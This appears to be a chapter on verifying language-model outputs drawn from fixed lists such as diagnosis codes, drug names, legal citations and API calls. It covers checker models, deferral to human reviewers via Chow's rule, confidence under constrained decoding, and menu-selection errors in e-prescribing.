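| API call | Result of a trial run | User's request |

The information about the case used to check an entry can't be derived from that entry. Suppose a model wrongly writes hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, and another program fills in the diagnosis by looking up what hydralazine treats. The drug and the diagnosis will match, but only because the program derived the diagnosis from the drug.

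### Comparing a code with its relatives

Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, built a content check for diagnosis codes that are nearly right. In one case, a patient had pain in the left knee, but the model wrote M25.561, the code for the right knee. Their system works in three steps:

1. **Generate.** A model reads the doctor's note and writes codes for it.
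2. **Expand.** Software adds each code's relatives in ICD-10-CM. These are its siblings, which share a parent category, its cousins, which share a grandparent, and codes that the official index links to it in one or two steps.
3. **Verify.** A model reads the note again, together with the candidates, and picks the best match.

In the knee example, the code for the left knee, M25.562, is a sibling of the wrong code, and the last step selected it.

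The researchers first tested the last step alone, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They expanded the list from the right code, so the candidates always included the right answer.

| Candidates | Accuracy with descriptions only | Accuracy with codes and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 88.3% | 82.1% |
| Cousins | 90.3% | 87.4% |
| Index links, one step | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| Index links, two steps | 87.4% | 85.4% |
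| All of these | 82.2% | 77.3% |

The model did better in every row when it saw only the official descriptions. It can compare a description such as "pain in left knee" with the note, and adding the code M25.562 gives it no more information about the patient.

The full system starts from the codes that a model generated, so the right code may not be among the candidates. The next table gives F1 scores out of 100 on 120 outpatient notes. The last column shows what a perfect choice among the candidates would have scored.

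| Model that generated the codes | Before verification | After verification | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, further trained | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD, an older specialised model | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

The paper describes this as an improvement for all models, although Sonnet's score fell slightly. It also credits the pipeline with raising Haiku's score by 16 points, from 41.6 to 57.6. Of those points, 15.3 came from further training on 67 notes and 0.7 from verification.

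Verification helped the better coders less because it can also replace a right code with a wrong relative. If a model gets a share g of the codes right and a perfect choice would raise this to h, verification helps only when it picks the right candidate more than g/h of the time. Treating F1 as a share of codes, which is only approximately correct, puts this threshold at about 77% for the original Haiku, 78% for PLM-ICD, and 84% or 85% for the other two. The verifying model's accuracy with all the relatives was 82.2%, above the first two thresholds but below the others. Newer models probably choose better, but they also generate better codes, which raises the threshold.

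The method can fix an error only if the right code is a relative of the wrong one. In one note, a model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and added a diabetes code. The other diabetes codes would have been just as wrong. In another case, the system replaced a code for abnormal lead in the blood with one for an unspecified substance, when the right code was in the next category. Yuan and colleagues consider the new code closer in meaning, but it is still the wrong code, even though it is valid. The last step therefore needs an option to reject all the candidates.

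### Comparing a drug with the patient's diagnoses

Hospitals used content checks for drugs long before language models. Galanter, Bryson and colleagues studied one at the University of Illinois hospital and its clinics in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* (2014). When a prescriber ordered certain drugs, software searched the patient's problem list, which records current conditions, for one that the drug treats. If it found none, it displayed an alert with likely diagnoses. The prescriber could add a diagnosis, ignore the alert or cancel the order.

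The researchers searched 127,458 alerts from 2006 to 2012 for cases where a prescriber abandoned an order after an alert and ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient within five minutes. Software found 731 such cases. Two clinicians then read the patients' charts separately, and a case counted as an intercepted error only if neither found a plausible reason for the first drug.

That left 176 intercepted errors, or 1.4 per 1,000 alerts. In 100 of them, the prescriber had switched from one form of fluticasone to the nasal form, so the original order had the right ingredient but the wrong product. Without these, the rate falls to about 0.6 per 1,000. The remaining errors included 16 orders for metoprolol, a heart drug, in place of metoclopramide, which treats nausea.

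The hospital had introduced the alerts to keep problem lists complete, so the intercepted errors were an extra benefit. A check used only to catch wrong drugs would be hard to justify at this rate. The study has no comparison group, and some prescribers might have noticed their mistakes anyway.

No one knows how many errors the alerts missed. If a patient already had high blood pressure on the problem list, a mistaken order for hydralazine would raise no alert. The hospital also limited the alerts mainly to common drugs with few uses, because drugs with many uses match too many conditions. The alerts covered hydralazine and caught two orders for it that should have been for the antihistamine hydroxyzine. They did not cover hydroxyzine, so they would have missed an order for it that should have been for hydralazine.

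The alerts can also make the problem list they depend on less accurate. A hurried prescriber might accept a suggested diagnosis just to continue, adding a false condition that appears to justify the wrong drug. Later orders for that drug would then raise no alert. An AI system that both updates the problem list and suggests drugs could introduce the same error without anyone accepting a suggestion.

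### Comparing the dispensed drug with the prescription

A pharmacy can make a simpler comparison, because it has a record of the drug the doctor ordered. An electronic prescription in the United States contains a product number, and pharmacy staff select a product from their own stock. The number on the selected product often differs from the one on the prescription even when the drug is the same, because each manufacturer's version has its own number.

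*Detecting Potential Medication Selection Errors During Outpatient Pharmacy Processing of Electronic Prescriptions* (Lester, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes software that used RxNorm to solve this problem. The software converted each product number to the RxNorm entry for its ingredient, strength and form, then compared the two entries. The researchers ran it on about 527,000 past prescriptions from a mail-order pharmacy.

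The software found 550 mismatches, of which four were clinically significant. Three involved the wrong ingredient. In one of these, the pharmacy's record showed a thyroid hormone instead of an antidepressant. The fourth involved the wrong strength. More than half of the other mismatches were differences in pack size, such as 4 tablets instead of 12. That is about 137 false alarms for each significant mismatch overall. If pharmacists had to dismiss each kind of harmless mismatch only once, the ratio would fall to about 23 to 1.

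Some of the four may not have been errors, since a doctor can approve a change by phone. Lester and colleagues also report that the check missed no errors, but they examined only the mismatches by hand and counted every match as correct, so they could not have found any errors it missed.

Comparing the dispensed drug with the prescription can catch the pharmacy's mistakes, but not the doctor's. If the doctor chose hydralazine by accident and the pharmacy dispensed it, the records match. Only a comparison with the patient's condition could catch that error.

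The same check could compare a model's output with the original prescription. Its alarms would probably be correct more often, because models make more mistakes than this pharmacy did. The software wrongly flagged about 0.1% of correct records. If a model chose the wrong drug in 1% of cases and the check caught every error, about 91% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 0.7% in the pharmacy.

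### Checking whether a real case supports a claim

A court citation can have the right name, volume and page but still misstate the law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models can find such errors when given the relevant text. The study took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them by replacing the case with an unrelated one or with another case cited in the same document, or by changing only the page number. Each prompt contained the paragraph with the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page. The model had to judge whether that text supported the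 claim.

The table shows results for five of the 14 model configurations on court opinions.

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Related case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
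| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

All the models almost always caught an unrelated case, but they caught 37% to 61% of wrong pages on court opinions and 52% to 83% on briefs. A wrong page is usually a smaller fault than a false claim about a case, since the support may be a few pages away. Legal analysts who checked a sample disagreed with 12% to 16% of the study's labels, so a few of the "wrong" pages may support the claim. The test still shows whether a model compares the claim with the text or merely recognises the topic.

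In one example, a brief quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, but its citation had been altered to point to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, its explanation described the page as "expressly" or "explicitly" supporting the point. A lawyer who read only the explanation would trust the citation more than before.

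When GPT-5 failed to notice that a cited page was wrong and the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could catch many of these errors if it allowed for small edits such as brackets, but it would not help with paraphrases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks. The false descriptions of the cases stayed in the brief, but a search for quotations would no longer find anything to check.

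Telling the models to look for the quoted words and to judge only the cited page raised both their detection rates and their false alarm rates. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 51.5% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 36.5%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 77.9%, up from 59.2%, but its false alarm rate tripled to 36.4%.

A cautious model's alarms can be useful even when its approval is only weak evidence that a citation is right. Suppose 10% of a brief's citations point to the wrong page. With the original prompt, about half of the citations Claude Opus 4.6 flagged would be wrong, but so would about 7% of those it approved.

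### When the checker has to find the text

Verma supplied the right text, but a checker in real use has to find it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave AI agents access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The agents had to find errors in 390 short texts, most of them excerpts from real briefs. The table shows the share of each kind of error that two of the agents caught.

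| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name that does not match the citation | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 caught more errors of every kind than Claude Code, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an inserted or known error, compared with 76% for Claude Code. Both percentages would probably be lower for ordinary briefs, because the researchers had inserted errors into half of the excerpts.

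The results for misstated holdings (the legal points that courts decided) may also be too favourable. Most of the misstated holdings in the full dataset came from a set of 300 statements by older language models, 258 of which were wrong. A checker that marked every statement in that set as wrong would score well without reading the decisions.

About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results for wrong pages. The test also included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better agents searched elsewhere before deciding.

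A checker can also work alongside the model that drafts the answer. In *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model drafts a legal answer and a second copy, the critic, compares each claim with the passage it cites. The critic receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the first copy's reasoning. On 148 claims that two people with legal training had also assessed, 80% of the critic's warnings were correct, and it flagged 88% of the poorly supported claims.

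Automatic rewriting based on these warnings made the answers worse. By default, the system accepts any correctly formatted draft and shows the critic's verdicts to the reader. Under this rule, 70.8% of answers were right and cited only passages the system had retrieved. When Qian and colleagues required nearly every claim to pass the critic, the system rewrote almost every answer and the figure fell to 48.1%. A check may therefore be too unreliable to control the output even if it is accurate enough to show readers where to look.

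### Argument checks and trial runs for API calls

For an API call, the service can supply the missing information. Suppose a user asks an assistant to archive a project called "Spring budget", and the model writes a request to delete project 4821. The request passes a membership check because the address exists and the number has the right format.

An *argument check* tests whether the values in the request refer to the right things. Before sending the request, the software fetches project 4821 and compares its name with the one the user gave. This would catch a number that belongs to another project, which the constraint in Maninger and colleagues' tests could not do. It would not catch a request that takes the wrong action on the right project.

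A *dry run* shows what a request would do without doing it. If the service supports one, the result might show that the request would delete one project and 212 tasks. Comparing that result with the word "archive" exposes the mistake. Checking only that the dry run succeeded would not expose it, because the deletion is a valid request. The database planning step in Rao and colleagues' system has the same limit.

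Where a service has no dry run, developers can send the request to a test copy and compare the records before and after. Before an action such as sending a message, the software can show the user the recipient and the text. The real record may change after the trial, and if it does, the software should check again.

These checks matter most for requests that the service would accept. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 21.5% of Claude Code's calls to the legal database were invalid because it guessed which tools were available instead of looking them up. Such calls fail without any content check. But if a user asks to archive a project and the model misreads "archive" as "delete", the service will accept the deletion request, and only a comparison with the user's instructions can reveal the error. If the same model reviews the dry run, it may repeat the mistake.

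### When a second model is independent enough

Developers often use a second model for this check. The second model adds useful information if it has evidence that the first lacked or tends to make different mistakes.

Asking the same model to check its answer in a fresh conversation is a weak check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical image questions, giving each one wrong answers from all six without revealing which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting its own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times the odds of accepting comparable errors from other models. The critic in GANDR has the same weakness, because hiding the first copy's reasoning does not change what the two copies learned in training.

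A model from another developer is usually better at checking answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models accepted more wrong answers from models in their own family and from models whose answers resembled theirs. But models from different developers also share errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap was greater among more accurate models.

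The cost of shared errors can be estimated with a simple formula. If n models have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other systems' outputs, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine models were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Adding models cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 4.8 in the first study and 2.6 in the second.

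A second model can be a useful check even if it is only partly independent of the first. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five holdings the court had cited, with a sixth option for "none of these". The right holding was missing from 31% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of all questions. This fell to 9.4% when its answer was accepted only if a second model, pplx-decider, gave the same one. pplx-decider returns a probability for each option rather than writing text, and it added only about 1% to the cost. Unnecessary reviews, where a person reviewed a question that did include the right holding, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, or about one extra review for each wrong citation avoided.

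The remaining 9.4% reflects how often the two models made the same error. When Gemini was wrong, pplx-decider chose the same wrong holding about half the time. On its own, pplx-decider was wrong on about 26% of questions. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 5% of questions, and they would choose the same wrong holding even less often. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap between these two kinds of model in grading tasks, and only small gains from combining them.

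Before relying on a second model to check the first, a hospital or law firm can collect a few hundred of the first model's known errors and count how many the second accepts. Two good models will agree on most cases because both are right, so their overall agreement rate is a poor substitute for this test. The test should give the second model the evidence it would have in use, such as the doctor's note or the text of the decision, and withhold the first model's explanation.

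## Deciding which outputs to send to a person

No check described so far catches every wrong entry, and having a person review every output would cancel most of the benefit of using a model. A system therefore needs a rule for choosing which outputs to send to a person, based on an estimate of how likely each one is to be wrong.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an output has a probability e of being wrong, acting on a wrong output costs C, and a review costs R. Acting without a review costs e × C on average. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, a review is worthwhile when

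e > R / C

This is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters. If a review costs $5 and a wrong billing code costs $100, the system should defer every code with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If a wrong drug costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and a person should probably review everything.

The next example applies the rule to 10,000 invented codes, in five groups with different error rates.

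| Group | Codes | Chance of error | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 |
| B | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| C | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| D | 600 | 25% | 150 |
| E | 400 | 60% | 240 |

Deferring more groups lowers the error rate among the codes that the system handles alone, but each further group yields fewer errors per review.

| Groups deferred | Handled automatically | Error rate of those | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
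|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.4% | $0 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| E | 96% | 3.1% | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| D and E | 90% | 1.7% | $5,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| C, D and E | 80% | 0.9% | $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| B, C, D and E | 60% | 0.5% | $20,000 | $3,000 | $23,000 |
| All | 0% | – | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

The total cost is lowest when the system sends the three groups above the 5% threshold to a person. A hospital that instead aimed for the lowest possible error rate would spend $10,000 reviewing group B to prevent only $4,000 of errors.

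Real reviewers make mistakes, and if they get a share w of the deferred cases wrong, the threshold rises to R/C + w. If w is 5%, the threshold doubles to 10%, and group C is no longer worth reviewing. The comparison of retries and reviewers in the earlier 10,000-output example follows from the same rule.

Chow's rule works only if the estimated probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the outputs with an estimated 2% chance of error are wrong. If the model is overconfident and the true error rate in group B is 8%, the group contains 160 errors, which cost $16,000. A $10,000 review would have caught them, but the outputs still go unreviewed under the rule.

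A hospital can correct for this by having experts code a sample from each group and using the measured error rates instead of the model's estimates. The model's score then only has to rank the cases well.

### Why confidence must come from before the mask

The obvious score is the probability the model assigned to its answer. Constrained decoding gives two such probabilities, one before the mask is applied and one after. Suppose each answer is a single token and the list contains drugs A and B.

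| | Patient 1, before | Patient 1, after | Patient 2, before | Patient 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 98% | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Drug B | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Unlisted drug | 1% | 0 | 98.99% | 0 |

The model assigns nearly all its probability to drug A for the first patient and to a drug that isn't on the list for the second. After masking, drug A has a confidence of 99% in both cases, so no threshold on the masked probability can separate them.

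The figure can be even more misleading when a name has several tokens. In the hydroxyzine example, once the model has written "hydroxy", the mask allows only one continuation. Rescaling gives that continuation a probability of 100%, whatever probability the model gave it before masking.

The software can recover an entry's original probability if it records Z, the permitted share of probability, at every step. It multiplies the entry's masked probability by all the values of Z, following the formula given earlier. The software has to save these values during generation, one extra number per token, because the finished output does not contain them.

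### Lower entropy under constraints

Another common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For one step of generation it is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers every possible token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely.

*When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how a constraint affects entropy. Its system, EvoRec, takes a description of a planned application and recommends web services for building it. EvoRec uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a mask, built from a prefix tree, that permits only the names of known services and prevents the model from naming the same one twice.

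Entropy was consistently lower with the mask than without it, which Fan and colleagues describe as a reduction in uncertainty. The mask reduces uncertainty about the next token by leaving fewer tokens to choose from, but it adds no information about which service is right for the application. The study did not test whether steps with lower entropy led to more correct recommendations.

Part of the fall in entropy may also come from how it was calculated. The paper's formula for the masked probabilities sets the forbidden ones to zero but doesn't rescale the rest to sum to one. If the entropy calculation also omits this step, masking can't raise entropy, because it only removes terms that are never negative. With rescaling, a mask can raise entropy. If a model gives 90% to an unlisted drug and 5% to each of two listed ones, masking the unlisted drug raises entropy from 0.39 to 0.69, using natural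 logarithms.

Entropy from before the mask has a different weakness. It is low whenever the model gives one answer nearly all the probability, even if that answer is not on the list. For the second patient above, it is only 0.06, lower than the first patient's 0.11, because nearly all the probability is on an unlisted drug.

A second measurement in the same study is more useful for deciding which outputs to send to a person. Fan and colleagues compared the probability of each token that the mask allowed with that of the token the model would otherwise have chosen. The gap was larger when fewer of the model's own choices were valid. Where about 20% were valid, the average difference in log-probability was around 0.5. If the logarithms are natural, the permitted token was typically about 61% as likely as the preferred one. The same gap at every token of a ten-token name would make the permitted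 choices about 150 times less likely in total than the preferred ones.

On the applications dataset, the mask raised recall, the share of the right services that the system found, from 22.4% to 68.5%. It raised precision, the share of recommended services that were in the answer key, from 8.9% to 23.3%. More than three-quarters of the recommended services were still not in the key, though some may have been reasonable choices that the application's developers did not make. Fan and colleagues also report that the constraint can stop the model from ending its list when it should, so the model adds wrong services. A version of the model given further training instead of EvoRec's method had 66.9% precision and slightly lower recall.

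### How CPTCoder computes confidence

CPTCoder, the procedure-coding system limited to 365 codes, shows a reviewer its suggested codes with a confidence score for each. Wang and colleagues built it from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and gave each code its own token. Its mask permits only these tokens, separators and the token that ends the output.

CPTCoder reached a micro-F1 (the F1 score over all codes pooled together) of 0.61 on 7,735 hospital reports chosen to include many rare codes and new combinations of codes. It scored 0.51 on 298 reports from another hospital. The same Llama model with further training but without the rest of the system scored 0.49 and 0.46 on the two sets. When every code counts equally, however rare, CPTCoder scored only 0.20 and 0.25.

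About 24% of the codes it suggested on the larger test were wrong, and all the wrong codes would pass a membership check. Together with the F1 score, this error rate implies that it also missed about half of the right codes.

The confidence scores come from a procedure with four steps:

1. The software uses *beam search*, which keeps several promising outputs at once, to produce a set of candidate code lists.
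2. It multiplies the probabilities of the codes in each list to get a weight.
3. It divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to 1.
4. A code's confidence is the total weight of the lists that contain it.

The third step hides poor candidates in the same way as masking. The table shows two invented reports with the same three candidate lists.

| Candidate list | Probability, report 1 | Probability, report 2 | Weight in both |
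|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.54 | 0.00054 | 60% |
| X and Z | 0.27 | 0.00027 | 30% |
| W | 0.09 | 0.00009 | 10% |

Code X has a confidence of 90% in both reports. In the first, the three lists together account for 90% of the model's probability. In the second, they account for less than a thousandth of it, and code X is just the most common code among three unlikely answers. If every list contains the same wrong code, that code has a confidence of 100%.

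The paper does not specify whether the software reads the probabilities before or after the mask. If it reads them before, CPTCoder could show the total from before the third step as a warning. That total would need adjusting, because a report with ten procedures has many plausible lists, each with a low probability. If the software reads the probabilities after the mask, some of the information needed for the warning is lost.

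The formula also gives some good codes low confidence, because it counts the probabilities of codes but ignores the probability of ending the list. Suppose the model gives X a 99% probability of being the first code and Y a 99% probability of following it. The list "X and Y" gets a weight of 0.98, but the list "X" gets 0.99, even though the probability of stopping after X was at most 1%. If these are the only candidates, Y's confidence is just under 50%, and a threshold would send Y to a person unnecessarily.

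The system also uses confidence to decide which codes to remove. The CPT rules forbid some pairs of codes on the same claim, and when the output contains such a pair, the software deletes the one with lower confidence. This can remove a correct code before the reviewer sees the list. A code missing from every candidate list has no score, so a threshold cannot flag it. The reviewer can find these omissions only by reading the report.

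Wang and colleagues say that the scores are useful for ranking but should not be treated as fully calibrated probabilities. They did not measure how accuracy changes with confidence or how many errors a given threshold would catch, so a hospital that wanted to bill high-confidence codes without review would have to measure both itself. The researchers advise against such use and leave the final choice of codes to a person.

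### Prediction sets

A system can also output every entry that might be right, instead of one entry with a score. A *prediction set* contains the right entry with a probability that the designer chooses in advance. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Experts code 500 past notes.
2. For each note, the software records the probability that the model gave to the right code.
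3. It sorts the 500 probabilities from lowest to highest and takes the 50th as the cut-off.
4. For a new note, the set contains every code with a probability at or above the cut-off.

If the new note comes from the same mix as the 500 old ones, the model's probability for its right code is equally likely to fall in any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. Only 50 of those places are below the cut-off, so the set misses the right code at most 10% of the time.

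The system can use the code automatically if the set contains only one, and send the note to a person if the set contains several or none. But the 90% is an average over all notes, so the error rate among notes with a single code can be higher than 10%. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 notes have a single-code set. The method allows 100 misses in total, and if all of them fall among those 700, about 14% of the automated codes are wrong. A hospital that needs to know the error rate for automated codes has to measure it directly.

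The guarantee holds even with masked probabilities, because it does not depend on how good the score is, but the sets are less useful. For the two patients above, a cut-off of 5% on the masked probabilities gives each patient a set containing only drug A. With the same cut-off on the original probabilities, the first patient still gets that set, but the second gets an empty set, which would send the second case to a person.

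The right entry must also be among the candidates. In the primary-care benchmark, the first ten search results contained no acceptable code for 16% of expressions, so a set drawn from those results could contain one for at most 84% of expressions.

### Other signals for deferral

A system does not have to rely on the model's own probability. Each of the signals below catches some errors and misses others.

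| Signal | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability before masking | Cases where the model was undecided | Wrong entries the model was sure of |
| High blocked probability | Replacements for something unlisted | Wrong listed entries that the model preferred |
| Failed first lookup | Replacements for something unlisted | Wrong listed entries on the first attempt |
| Disagreement between methods | Errors that only one method makes | Errors that both make |
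| Abstention | Cases where the model recognises that nothing fits | Cases where it does not |

Blocked probability and a failed lookup both indicate that the model would have written something outside the list, but they can give different results for the same case. In the earlier example with two listed drugs, the unconstrained model writes an unlisted name 58% of the time. But if the masked model starts with drug B's opening, the mask blocks only 10% of the probability on that path, so the case looks safe. The other 48 points belong to unlisted names that start with drug A's opening, which the model did not take.

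A first draft without the mask can reveal this. If the software always picks the most probable token, the draft will start like A but end as the unlisted drug, so the lookup will fail. The system can record the failure before running again with the mask. A code is only a few tokens long, so the second run usually takes little extra compute. But if the software picks tokens at random, a single draft would miss the problem 42% of the time.

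Blocked probability also causes false alarms over formatting. A model that was about to write "The code is M54.50" puts most of its probability on "The", which the mask removes, even though the model would have gone on to give the right code. Fan and colleagues report that their model occasionally gave high probability to brackets and separators that the constraint did not allow. Its tokenizer also merged commas with neighbouring punctuation, which made the system stop after a single service until the researchers introduced a special separator. Designers can reduce these false alarms by letting the model write its introduction freely and measuring blocked probability only within the entry.

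Disagreement is the only signal in the table that can reveal a wrong answer when that answer is on the list and the model was sure of it. RxMap's confidence labels use this signal, and in Demir's legal test, accepting an answer only when a second model agreed roughly halved the wrong citations. Checking for disagreement requires an extra run.

These signals work better together than alone. A hospital can record all of them for a few thousand cases with known answers, then fit a simple statistical model that combines them to estimate the probability of error used in Chow's rule.

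### How readily current models guess

Abstention as a signal depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions from fields that include health, law and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is therefore a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong.

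These rates differed widely between models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model that gets many answers right can still guess at the questions it can't answer.

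The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the hallucination rate, it gives the approximate split for three of the models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

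This is the same trade-off as in the table of deferred codes. If a person answers every question in the fourth column correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 is the cheapest of the three when a wrong answer costs less than about 1.6 times as much as a review. Gemini 4 Carbon is cheapest when a wrong answer costs between 1.6 and 5 times as much, and Gemini 4 Argon is cheapest above that. A fair comparison would also apply a confidence threshold to Claude's answers, since some of its 17% may have come with low confidence.

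The rates can change quickly between versions. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The October update removed questions that were public or had become too easy and revised faulty ones, so scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable. When the benchmark began a year earlier, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

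The ranking may be different when models choose codes for doctors' notes instead of recalling facts. In the test with questions about the Arctic, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, which fits its 92% here. But ChatGPT Astra abstained most often in that test, while two of Google's smaller Gemini models rarely did. A hospital should therefore test the exact model it plans to use on its own notes, and repeat the test after every upgrade.

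### Checking the cases that nobody reviews

If people review only deferred cases, the hospital never learns how many of the accepted cases are wrong, so it also needs to send a random sample of those to a reviewer. In the example with five groups, 0.9% of the 8,000 accepted codes were wrong. Measuring that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,300 reviews, which cost about $6,500 at $5 each. That is a lot for a single batch of 10,000 codes, but a hospital can spread the sample over several months.

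The measured rates also go out of date when the list changes. After the October update of ICD-10-CM, a hospital has no past cases for measuring how often the model is right about the 190 new codes. It can send every use of a new code to a person until it has enough results to measure this. It should do the same for the older codes that used to cover the same conditions, because a model that has not learned the new codes will probably keep using the old ones with high confidence.

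## What human reviewers catch and miss

The deferral examples assumed that a reviewer gets 95% or even all of the cases right. Whether real reviewers do that well depends partly on what they see on the screen when they decide. People who choose from a closed vocabulary also pick entries that are valid but wrong, a problem hospitals had long before language models.

### Picking the next drug on the menu

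When hospitals replaced paper prescriptions with software, doctors began to choose drugs from menus. Savage, Cornford and colleagues (2010), in *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, studied an English hospital whose system mainly made sure that each order was for a drug on the hospital's list, in a dose and form the pharmacy could supply. Pharmacy staff described doctors who had mistakenly ordered the drug next to the intended one on the menu. One order was for methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, instead of methotrimeprazine, a sedating antipsychotic. Another was for ethamsylate, a treatment for bleeding, instead of ethambutol, a treatment for tuberculosis.

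The staff thought these mistakes were very unlikely in handwritten orders because the drugs are so different. A doctor writing by hand has to spell out the whole name, and a slip usually leaves a misspelling that a pharmacist can query. If the doctor accidentally selects the next line on a menu, the result is a complete, correctly spelled order for another drug.

*A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox, 2020) found similar views in interviews with ten doctors, seven pharmacists and six nurses at a large hospital in the English Midlands. Eighteen of the 23 named wrong selections from drop-down lists as a problem. They said that the software suggests a drug after the first few letters and that touch screens make it easy to hit the wrong line. One junior doctor said that with handwriting, "you know what you're writing". Because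 the 18 is a count of volunteers' opinions, it can't be read as an error rate.

Default settings cause a similar error without any wrong click. In one of the interviews, a doctor described a patient who took 10 mg of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. When the team switched the patient from tablets to a liquid, the software filled in 5 mg three times a day, which raised the daily dose by half. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) reports similar accounts from discussion groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at two hospitals, in which doctors sometimes accepted a proposed order they had not intended. One doctor estimated that 30% to 40% of the notes pharmacists left on prescriptions were about doses that differed from the software's standard dose.

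Those notes show that a second person can catch such errors. Savage and colleagues also reviewed the records of 75 patients and found 85 errors in prescribing or giving drugs, but they could not identify slips on the menu, because a record shows which drug the doctor ordered, not which one the doctor meant. When a pharmacist queried a dose, doctors in the discussion groups also often could not tell whether a colleague had chosen it on purpose.

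### How far the comparison with constrained decoding goes

A menu and a mask both prevent misspelled and invented drug names, but both can produce silent substitutions. Both also group drugs with similar spellings. Methotrexate and methotrimeprazine share their first seven letters, so they appear near each other in an alphabetical menu and share a branch in a prefix tree.

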